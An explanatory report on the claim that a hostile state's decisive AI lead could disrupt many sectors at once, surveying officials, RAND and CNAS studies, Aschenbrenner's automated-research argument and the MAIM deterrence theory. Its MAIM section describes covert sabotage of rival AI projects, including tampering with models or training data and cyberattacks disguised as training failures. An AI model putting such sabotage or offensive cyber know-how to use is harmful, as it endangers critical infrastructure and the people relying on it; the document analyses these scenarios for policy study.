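# The risk that a hostile state's decisive lead in artificial intelligence could disrupt many sectors at once

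## The claim and the steps it depends on

The United States and China are the two main developers of frontier artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. Some officials and analysts, most of them American, argue that a hostile state with a large enough lead in AI could disrupt finance, energy, communications, logistics, industry and defence at the same time. They nearly always mean China. Versions of the argument come up in debates over chip exports, data centre construction and proposals to slow AI development.

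### Who makes the claim, and in what words

Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy think tank, stated the multi-sector part of the claim most plainly in a column of late April 2026. The column was about Mythos, a model to which its American developer, Anthropic, was restricting access because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Citing reports that Mythos could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in systems that support finance, communications and critical infrastructure, Kempe concluded that "your banks, internet services, and water treatment systems all grow more vulnerable". That sentence is about an American model, and "more vulnerable" is much weaker than "disrupted". Later in the column, Kempe describes China's government as moving quickly to turn AI to strategic advantage over the United States. He connects the two passages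 with his expectation that the balance between attack and defence will shift towards whoever exploits AI first.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, put the stakes far higher when he said "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" at a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China were to "pull away" on AI, and indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country. He had made a milder version of the point in June, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In the September remarks quoted by the press, Bessent named no civilian sectors and did not explain how the harm would occur. The Straits Times took him to be answering Americans who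 object to data centres near their homes, which is a reason to read his remarks as advocacy rather than a forecast.

NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* quotes Bessent saying "pulled away" but paraphrases him as warning of China pulling "ahead". The paraphrase is weaker, since a country can be ahead by a few weeks. "Pulled away" implies a gap that the rival cannot soon close, and only a gap of that kind could support a conclusion as strong as his.

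Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, came closest to describing how such a lead would work. His written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), listed five problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people at most mental work, could raise. One was the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a tool so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that a first strike would leave the enemy unable to launch a cyberattack in return. Another was a broader shift in national power, which he thought had historically depended more on the ability to adopt a technology than on inventing it first.

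Mitre presented both as possibilities. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) records that, under questioning, he advised the government to plan for several contingencies, including one in which "the Chinese get ahead". SMA hosted a talk by him that June, and its summary, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), reports that he said no wonder weapon yet existed. He said this before Mythos appeared, but a model that finds and exploits flaws, as Kempe describes Mythos, is still some way from a weapon that disarms an opponent.

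None of the three men makes the whole claim. Kempe lists several sectors but describes no attack by a hostile state, Bessent refers to a hostile state and a decisive outcome but names no sectors, and Mitre describes a military mechanism. The full claim combines their statements, and the links between them need separate support.

The idea is older than current AI systems. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, traces an early definition of AGI to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, which described machines usable in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2023 that he worried about AI producing cyber weapons and bioweapons that had no reliable defence, most likely through models stolen from the United States or built with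 American technology. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, Senator Mike Rounds warned that the United States might soon be the one catching up, as he opened the hearing at which Mitre testified. The Miami Herald reported that Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned Wall Street banks over Mythos in April 2026.

### What the terms can mean

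An *AI lead* is one state's advantage over another in the capability, computing power or use of AI. People usually state it in months. In 2026 Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, while David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said six to nine, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Such figures generally compare only *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, told the 2025 hearing that AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that a country could be ahead on one and behind on another. States can also be compared by how widely they use AI. Analysts at JPMorganChase describe the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption at scale, so both governments could believe they were winning.

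A lead in capability is also hard to keep when developers publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Publishing these models is one channel of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its first developers to other firms, sectors and countries.

Definitions of AGI vary widely. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. METR uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper sets a much lower bar, counting the ChatGPT of that time as "emerging" AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, reports that most of its contributors'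 definitions shared human-level performance or better, a general scope and some autonomy. A prediction about what AGI would let China do therefore means little unless its author specifies whether AGI is a chatbot or a system that can do most non-physical work at an expert level.

AI could affect many sectors as a *general-purpose technology* or as a means of attacking *critical infrastructure*. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of an economy uses and that keeps improving. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, finance, health care and telecommunications whose failure would seriously harm a country. An adversary with better general-purpose technology might outcompete foreign firms in one industry after another over several years, while one that broke into critical infrastructure might stop services within hours. People who warn of "disruption"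 often do not say which they mean.

A state can be called "hostile" because it intends to attack or merely because it is a rival. George Washington University quotes a speaker named Bajraktari, who called the AI contest zero-sum and expected whoever came first to "set the rules of the road" for everyone else. That prospect is serious, but it involves no sabotage. According to Axios, American officials and lawmakers fear China's use of powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decision-making. Of these, cyber operations are the most direct way to disrupt a bank or a water plant.

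A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on rivals who cannot effectively resist. Nuclear weapons make such a lead harder to achieve. James Fearon, in the Kreps collection, argues that even a state with massive advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. An adversary could therefore do great damage to a country's economy without having a decisive advantage.

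"Sector" and "at once" are also ambiguous. An attacker could disrupt banks, hospitals and airlines through a single target if they all run on the same software. A product, supplier or network that several sectors rely on in this way is a *shared dependency*. "At once" could mean that systems are vulnerable at the same time, fail at the same time, or change during the same decade. In SMA's summary, Mitre compares AGI to a team of geniuses producing transformative outcomes "in different sectors and industries at once", but the comparison is about how widely AGI could be useful, not about an attack. The strong version of the claim requires failures that overlap in time, so that engineers repairing the power supply cannot count on working telephones or payments.

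### Two claims that resemble it

AI may disrupt many sectors whichever country leads. METR expects AGI to be able to automate cognitive tasks in software, law, finance, medicine, design and engineering, and it does not tie this to who builds the system. Harms that would be the same if the United States stayed comfortably ahead do not show that an adversary's lead is dangerous. Job losses in finance would still occur in that case, and so would much of the danger from the old flaws that Mythos can find in banking software, since criminals as well as states could exploit them.

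Misuse by criminals or terrorists is a separate risk. Mitre lists it separately among his five problems, describing a "malicious mentor" that walks non-experts through making dangerous weapons. Fearon considers this spread of destructive capability a greater threat than war between great powers. In practice, governments also treat misuse separately from the risk of a rival state's lead. Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) that American and Chinese delegations were working in May 2026 on a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models, while Bessent insisted that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance".

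Misuse becomes easier as AI capability spreads, but that same spread ends a decisive lead. Releasing a strong open-weight model, for example, raises the danger from criminals but shrinks the developer's lead, because every rival can run the same model.

### Five steps

With these neighbouring claims set aside, the argument has five steps:

1. An adversary gets ahead in AI.
2. Its lead is large, and it lasts.
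3. The adversary turns the lead into power it can use.
4. That power reaches several sectors.
5. The effects arrive faster than defenders can recover.

All five steps must hold, so the probability of the whole claim is the probability that the state gets ahead, multiplied by the probability of each later step given the ones before it. For illustration, if each of these probabilities were 70 percent, the total would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The steps are far from independent, because a very large lead would make every later step more likely. Someone who assigned 70 percent to each step without considering this would underestimate the total probability.

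Whether an adversary is ahead is mostly a question of measurement. Benchmark results, chip counts and expert judgement all help to answer it, but they work best on what developers make public. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that China may well have very good systems it keeps private.

Some warnings apply even if the adversary never takes the lead. Defence Matters describes an argument by Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, that China could soon have a cyber capability comparable to Mythos. His Financial Times article, *China's own Mythos is coming*, puts China's best models about seven months behind and treats those months as the time available to harden American digital infrastructure. McGuire is comparing Chinese attackers with American defences. On his account, a country that trails in AI could still do the damage,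 so his warning is different from Bessent's and more plausible.

Evidence on how large an AI lead could be and how long it could last comes from economic models of an AI race and from the history of how earlier technologies spread. Recent events suggest that leads are hard to keep. US agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American frontier models since at least late 2024. A senior American official told Kempe that OpenAI and Google were not far behind Anthropic's Mythos. But these cases concern American leads, and a Chinese lead built on secret models might be easier to keep.

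Turning a lead into power depends on adoption, the step on which theory, military history and government exercises are most informative. Tadross complained to the Senate that the Pentagon had not launched a new AI programme in nearly a decade, while the Chinese military had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024 alone. He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and the contracts may not have produced working weapons. But if he was even roughly right, a country can build strong AI models and still be slow to use them.

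Past state cyber operations and large accidental outages are the best guide to whether a hostile state with a decisive lead in AI could disrupt several sectors at once, because they show what attackers have managed to do and which dependencies sectors actually share. Exercises cannot settle the question because their designers decide in advance what the attack achieves.

Outages also show how long recovery takes, and exercises show where officials hesitate. Defenders have AI as well, and David Ferris of the AI company Cohere urged the Pentagon at the same hearing to use it for attack and defence. After Mythos appeared, the White House, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve began efforts to harden critical infrastructure, according to the Financial Times article. They could do this because Anthropic had announced what the model could do, whereas a hostile state with a similar tool would have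 good reason to keep it secret.

### The same argument in Beijing

Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, and if the American estimates above are right, the first step already holds. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cybersecurity risks to his country's critical infrastructure, as Martin reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. This suggests that a lead of some months does not by itself cause disruption, but the evidence is weak because the United States may have had the means and no wish to use them.

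The fullest Chinese version of the claim is a text by an unverified author, reposted on a mailing list under the title *I heard a Chinese AI researcher had written about his fears*. The writer reasons that even Chinese-made software contains open-source code used worldwide, and that an adversary with powerful AI could find and stockpile hundreds of undisclosed flaws in it. The writer fears that in a crisis China's power grids, finance and transport would be "as fragile as paper". The text includes a hostile state, a shared dependency and several affected sectors, while none of Kempe, Bessent or Mitre includes all three. It also reveals a difficulty for the attacker, whose own country runs much of the same code and stays exposed to every flaw it leaves unrepaired.

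Beijing worries more about other AI risks than about this one. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen put social stability first, meaning deepfakes and influence operations, and cyber threats second. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* that the government sees AI as closer to electricity or the automobile, and manageable through regulation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in the same article that China fears "security" may become a pretext for restricting its technology.

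Beijing can see American warnings about a Chinese lead as such a pretext, and Washington can see Chinese efforts to escape American dominance as a bid for dominance. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of its actual state. A government that feared its rival was close to a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it, even if the rival's strike was technically impossible.

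## Theoretical arguments that an AI lead could be decisive

No state has held a decisive lead in AI, so the case that one is possible rests on reasoning about systems nobody has built. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has received comparatively little rigorous attention. Most existing work concerns the second and third of the five steps: whether a lead could become large and lasting, and whether its holder could turn it into power. This work usually assumes that the United States is ahead, but the same logic would apply equally to China.

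### How a lead of months could grow

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up so much that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). At that pace, a few months could separate systems about as capable as people from far more capable ones. The state with the better systems would then have superhuman hacking abilities and billions of drones.

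Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine" and divide it into three claims. The first is that automated research puts the leader too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The second is that the resulting AI produces new weapons and industrial capacity, which together give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The third is that the leader uses that advantage, by threat or by force, to shut down every other AI programme, making its position permanent. The paper surveys expert opinion and does not endorse the doctrine. It also describes an "extinction doctrine", in which people lose control of the technology whoever builds it, and a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance of power.

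*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, puts rough numbers on the first claim. It uses "intelligence recursion" to mean AI research that needs no people. If a developer had a system that did world-class research at 100 times human speed and ran 10,000 copies of it, they would supply as much raw labour as a million researchers. The paper adds that even a much smaller effect, a tenfold speedup overall, would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

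At that rate, a state that began recursive self-improvement six months before its rival would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival started. ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. This is the strongest reason to take a lead of months seriously, and it explains why people who expect automated research care about gaps that look trivial today.

But the rival then begins its own recursion. If it follows the same path at the same speed, it reaches every level of capability six months after the leader did. The gap in capability may be enormous while both sides are accelerating, but it shrinks once progress levels off. A head start is therefore decisive only if the leader can exploit it within those six months or can stop the rival from following. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he thought armed forces without superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better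 than people at nearly all mental work, would become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". A rival a few months behind would have superintelligence before then unless somebody held it back.

It is also unclear whether research would accelerate in this way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by Miles Brundage and a co-author on diminishing returns to computing power and data, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. But AI might find more efficient ways of training AI, and each gain could help to find the next. The paper leaves the question open because nobody knows whether those gains would themselves shrink.

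Recent experience supports parts of both positions. AI systems are beginning to generate hypotheses, run experiments and write up results with little human help, according to Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), but they do best where a machine can check the answer. Many results in AI research can be checked this way, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster. Far fewer can be in weapons development, manufacturing and military planning, so AI could speed up its own development a great deal and weapons development much less.

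In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. In April 2026, however, an official told Kempe that OpenAI and Google were close behind Anthropic. The prediction also covered later models, so it could still come true, but so far several companies have kept pace with each other.

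### Strategic monopoly, wonder weapons and slower shifts in power

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the most dangerous result of a state getting far ahead in AI would be a "superweapon", which could bring one of two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. They compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

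Their examples of the lesser level include next-generation drones, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, and an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could "suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure". That cyberweapon is almost exactly what the multi-sector claim describes, and they place it below the nuclear threshold. So a hostile state would need a strategic monopoly only if it wanted to disrupt many sectors without fear of nuclear retaliation.

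Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how a state would build such a weapon. They come closest in a passage on terrorism, where they suggest that hackers could make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that could burn out transformers that take years to replace. They also argue that attackers have a lasting advantage against critical infrastructure because its operators often leave software unpatched for years, either because the system cannot stop running or because the supplier has gone out of business. These are reasons to expect successful attacks on particular systems, but to work "comprehensively" a single campaign would have to make thousands of different systems fail, and the paper offers no argument that one could.

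RAND's "wonder weapon" resembles the superweapon, but RAND treats it more cautiously. In his Senate testimony, Mitre distinguished it from a broader shift in national power. Rivals could watch such a shift unfold over years, whereas a wonder weapon might take its victim completely by surprise.

Writers on AI dominance often group sudden attacks with slower economic advantages. Amadori and colleagues, drawing on RAND and Aschenbrenner, list cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate alongside the automation of key industries. A rival has time to respond to automated factories but may not have time to respond to a disabling cyberattack, so evidence that one could be decisive is poor evidence that the other could be.

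Mitre has since put more weight on adoption. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including the races to bring AI into national security organisations, into the economy and into the technology that other countries use. They argue that reaching the frontier first is not enough to win. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models how an economic lead might still become permanent through feedback, but that would happen slowly rather than through a strike.

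### A sudden leap and a broken nuclear deterrent

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the AI race, sets out two conditions under which the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The paper responds to calls for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, such as the "Manhattan Project-like program" that a congressional commission recommended in 2024.

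The first condition is an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If capability rose gradually, other states could keep rough parity by developing their own systems, and they would have time to see what was coming and interfere. The second condition is that superintelligence undermines military deterrents, above all an opponent's *second-strike capability* (its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack).

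Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions without arguing that either is likely to hold. They aim to show that anyone who believes both should fear a race. They also limit the claim to superintelligence. With AGI, they write, a state might benefit by spreading it through its economy, and being first to develop it might matter little.

On the first condition, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI capability as a series of levels numbered from one upwards. Believers in a winner-takes-all race seem to imagine that some level gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below it, including a rival one level behind. But there may be no such level. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 and still have no great advantage over one at level 29. *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, goes further and says that no single threshold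 confers decisive advantage, but it does not discuss what would happen if AI research sped up. If progress became fast enough, a rival six months behind a state at level 30 could be at level 15, and the leader might then dominate it even without such a threshold.

Nuclear deterrence is harder to overcome. Aschenbrenner believed the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that sensors could create a "transparent ocean" by revealing submarines, that AI could locate every mobile launcher, and that a "fog of war machine" could confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are sceptical of decisive leads, but agree that better tracking of warheads and fast autonomous attacks on command systems could endanger second-strike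 capability.

Yet the side that hides its weapons can use AI too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, in Homeland Security Newswire, reports that Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND expect AI to improve the search for military targets but also to help armed forces run sophisticated deception campaigns. They think the contest between hiding and finding can stay open if militaries invest in countermeasures. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI-designed shield could be a superweapon, but they also note that the American Strategic Defense Initiative spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War and never produced an impermeable shield. They use the example to show that attack tends to beat defence, which counts against their own suggestion.

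The attacker would also have to succeed almost completely. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing one major city to do it. If that is right, a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of an opponent's arsenal would still fail, and the attacker would have to trust an untested system with its own survival. The collection by Kreps and colleagues contains opposing views on whether AGI will change the nuclear balance at all or will mainly give more actors destructive power.

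Mueller's point about the danger of false beliefs applies here too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing RAND work by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, warn that the mere impression that an adversary can find one's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. A government that feared this would keep its forces closer to hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous warnings seriously.

### Theft, mass and time

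*Against racing to AGI* grants most of what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI is feasible soon, but doubts that the winner would dominate. One reason is that a state that falls behind could steal the leader's model, though it would need the skill to run and improve it. The paper uses a five-level security scale, on which level five means that a company can withstand top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. It reports that AI companies generally reach level two or three and are very unlikely to reach four or five within a few months.

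The objection that a rival could steal the leading model is strong, but it weakens as research speeds up. A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, so if research were moving at ten times its normal speed, a model stolen in January would be badly out of date by June. The thief also needs enough chips to run it. In addition, the evidence on security comes from American companies, and a Chinese project inside a government facility might be harder to penetrate.

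Another reason an AI lead might not be decisive is that wars still need large numbers of weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw this point from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. Robotics has progressed slowly, so a highly capable model might design a drone long before any factory could build a million. Similarly, in a RAND study, Burdette and colleagues expect quantity to matter more relative to quality as AI makes uncrewed systems cheaper.

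The need for mass shifts the danger from the country with the best model toward the country with the factories. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. A Chinese lead in models would add to that capacity, so the need for mass is less reassuring to American readers than to Chinese ones.

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes a lead of a few months as effectively meaningless militarily, because armed forces need years to absorb AI and gain an advantage from it. Aaron Estes of the security company Binary Defense, quoted in the article, thinks that once models are "good enough" the advantage passes to whoever deploys them fastest. A state with slightly worse models could then gain the advantage if its institutions moved faster.

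Neither large forces nor an attacker's slowness in adopting AI protects a state much against cyberattack. An attacker can copy software without a factory, and an intelligence agency can give its hackers a new model much faster than an army can reorganise around drones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first state to get such tools gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. It can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them and plant exploits in an opponent's software as a deterrent.

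Danzig's second possibility suggests that a short lead might have lasting effects, because access that a state gains during its three months of advantage can survive after rivals catch up, as long as the victim does not find it. Foreign Affairs argues more broadly, for an American audience, that breakthroughs will spread rapidly to rivals, so the government needs institutions that can quickly turn each one into a lasting advantage. A hostile state with such institutions might not need a long lead or a strategic monopoly. It would still have to keep its access hidden, and Burdette and colleagues expect AI to make networks more resilient in the long run, although some attacks will always succeed.

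### From AI superiority to winnings

Andrew Lohn gives the most systematic account of how a lead in AI can fail to bring an advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, written in September 2026 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he begins by complaining that policymakers are trying to win a race without knowing what the prize is. He argues that neither developing AI nor deploying it is a sufficient goal, and that AI should be a means to a larger economic or military victory.

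Lohn describes a chain of steps from AI superiority to "winnings" such as profit or victory in war. After a state develops and deploys AI, the AI must give it a specific competitive advantage. The state must also have a theory of victory, which is a plan for how that advantage leads to success despite the adversary's efforts to prevent it. Any step can fail. For example, a state can have the best model but gain no particular advantage from it, or gain a clear advantage but have no workable plan for using it.

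There are too many possible uses of AI to judge one at a time, so Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage. He illustrates them with cases from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance, and asks how much superior AI would help in each. Its effect may be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. As a hypothetical example of the last, a trading firm with a faster model could lose more money than its slower competitors if the model's mistakes also reached the market first.

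He expects some decisive advantages but not many. Limits unrelated to AI, bottlenecks and the adversary's countermeasures would reduce their number, and the AI superiority itself may be "too small and fleeting". The same model's advantage could also vary by target. A tool that finds software flaws quickly might be decisive against an unpatched server on the internet and negligible against a generator with manual controls. A country contains both kinds of target, so one impressive capability would not easily cause many sectors to fail.

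Even a decisive competitive advantage may not secure victory, because the adversary can refuse to compete on those terms. Lohn describes six theories of victory, including cooperation, dominance and denial. Cooperation seeks mutual gains, for example by spreading the supply chain across partners. Dominance, which Lohn calls the primary American approach to AI, means that a stronger competitor enforces its will on a weaker one that has little recourse. Denial means preventing an adversary from achieving its goals, as the United States tries to do with export controls and intellectual property protection.

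A hostile state that disrupted American banks, ports and power plants would more plausibly be trying to hinder the United States than to control it. It might, for example, want to delay a military deployment for two weeks. This goal is much more modest than the one most theorists of decisive advantage have in mind, and it requires a smaller AI lead. But disruption alone would not bring victory, so the attacker would also need a reason to believe that the United States would give up during those two weeks and not retaliate.

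Lohn says he bases his conclusion on examples from games and markets as well as security. Because these examples involve ordinary competition, a sudden leap of the kind Aschenbrenner describes could overturn that conclusion. Still, the leap remains a conjecture, and the bottlenecks Lohn names exist today.

### What the steps imply together

Lohn's chain covers roughly the first three of the five steps. The claim about simultaneous disruption also requires that the lead reach several sectors and that its effects outpace recovery. In the earlier example, each of the five steps had a probability of 0.7, given the steps before it, and the whole claim had a probability of 0.17. At 0.9 per step the result rises to 0.59, and at 0.5 it falls to 0.03. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probability of any step, but they show how much modest differences of opinion affect the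 result. If one analyst rates every step "very likely" and another rates every step "fairly likely", the first can put the whole claim above 0.5 and the second below it.

The results change if the probability of each step was estimated without assuming that the earlier steps hold. Suppose each probability depends only on whether automated research produces a sudden leap, and the odds of a leap are even. Each step has a probability of 0.95 with a leap and 0.45 without one, so the average for each step is still 0.7. The claim as a whole now has a probability of about 0.40, more than double the earlier 0.17. Nearly all of that probability comes from the case with a leap, so much of the disagreement about decisive leads may be about automated research.

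Other connections between the steps lower the overall probability. The more likely a lead seems to last, the more reason rivals have to steal or sabotage it, so success at the second step may make the third less likely. And if McGuire is right that a state could do serious damage while trailing in AI, the first two steps are unnecessary. Assigning each of the remaining three a probability of 0.7 gives 0.34, but each would probably be less likely without a lead, and the conclusion would no longer be about leads.

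### What rivals would do before a lead matured

Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on a state's motive to act before its rival gains a decisive advantage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Because every state can expect this, none completes its bid. Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers.

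Sabotage would escalate by stages:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly tamper with the model or its training data, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks hit a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or other physical weapons strike the data centre, a step the authors consider probably unnecessary.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

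Protecting a project against all this would be very hard. The authors estimate that building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in. The authors recommend that states accept this vulnerability, much as the superpowers did when they limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. They also recommend that states make the stages of escalation clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services.

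If MAIM works, the argument for a strategic monopoly fails, because no state can complete the project that would give it one. The same paper therefore describes an overwhelming advantage and predicts that no state will gain it. For MAIM to fail, a state would have to hide its project or convince its rivals that the project was harmless. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. They add that rivals might also hold back if they did not grasp the technology's importance or believed they could win the race themselves, but the leader's victory would be uncertain in a race that close.

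MAIM also has problems. Deterrence requires a government to know what it would suffer and why, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks that look like ordinary training failures. Such an attack may delay a project, but it does not warn the government. States may also disagree about which projects are destabilising, especially if capability rises smoothly with no obvious threshold. The later stages of MAIM include strikes on power plants and threats to non-AI targets, so a state that was behind could cause some of the disruption people fear from a decisive lead while trying to prevent one.

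*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay written in reply, calls MAIM compelling but objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Supporters of MAIM can answer that they are describing what frightened states will do anyway. They may be right, but that does not mean governments should prepare for sabotage before trying to make restraint work.

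Whether restraint can work depends on what each state would gain by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use illustrative payoffs to set out the usual view, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races alone gets 4, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If neither races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. After counting the catastrophic risks of a race, they lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1, but a state whose rival races still does better by racing too, since it would get 0 by holding back.

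Katzke and Futerman model the race as a different game because they doubt that even the winner would be better off for having raced. The winner might provoke a war, lose control of its own system or see its democracy fall to whoever ran the project. If those dangers reduce the payoff for racing alone to below 3, a state will race only when it expects its rival to do so. They call this a trust dilemma, which inspections can solve. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

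RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rivals that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries and then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat. Restraint can last when cheating is detectable and there is time to punish it. As the rivals come to believe that AGI is near, that time runs out, so verification is least effective when they are most tempted to cheat. A government without a clear view of its own companies also cannot prove that it is complying.

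In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race poses serious risks to the United States when the racers expect an overwhelming and enduring *first-mover advantage*, the benefit of getting a technology before rivals do. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster during the race, not to win or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new military capabilities.

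The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant having forces tough enough that leaders did not need to respond at once. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (September 2026), Mueller recalls that both superpowers feared a surprise attack in the 1950s. By the late 1960s their arsenals could survive one, and crises became less intense. David Frelinger says this made the system better able to withstand mistakes. Mueller and Frelinger compare the path to AGI to shooting the rapids, a kind of race in which surviving is a large part of the task.

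Their worry about beliefs has some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. The participants were discussing an invented crisis, and those who already favoured aggressive policies may have been more ready to believe in the advantage.

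Advocates of racing can reply that the belief in a decisive AI lead may be true even if it is dangerous. If a rival could disarm the United States in a single attack, resilience would not be enough, and the government would regret having focused on it. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy relies on a long transition in which AI advances faster in some fields than in others and leaders have time to adapt. It would lose much of its value if AI advanced suddenly. Unlike racing, however, making systems sturdier would also help against a hostile state that never took the lead.

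## How one country's AI lead could affect several sectors together

A state could use AI to gain a decisive lead in one field without affecting others. If China used AI to find every American submarine, it would transform naval warfare but would not disrupt banking. Today's AI is likely to produce such uneven results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, calls the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because the same system can do very well at some tasks and fail badly at others. Anyone who expects an AI lead to disrupt many sectors therefore has to explain how disruption would spread from one sector to another and why it would affect them at the same time.

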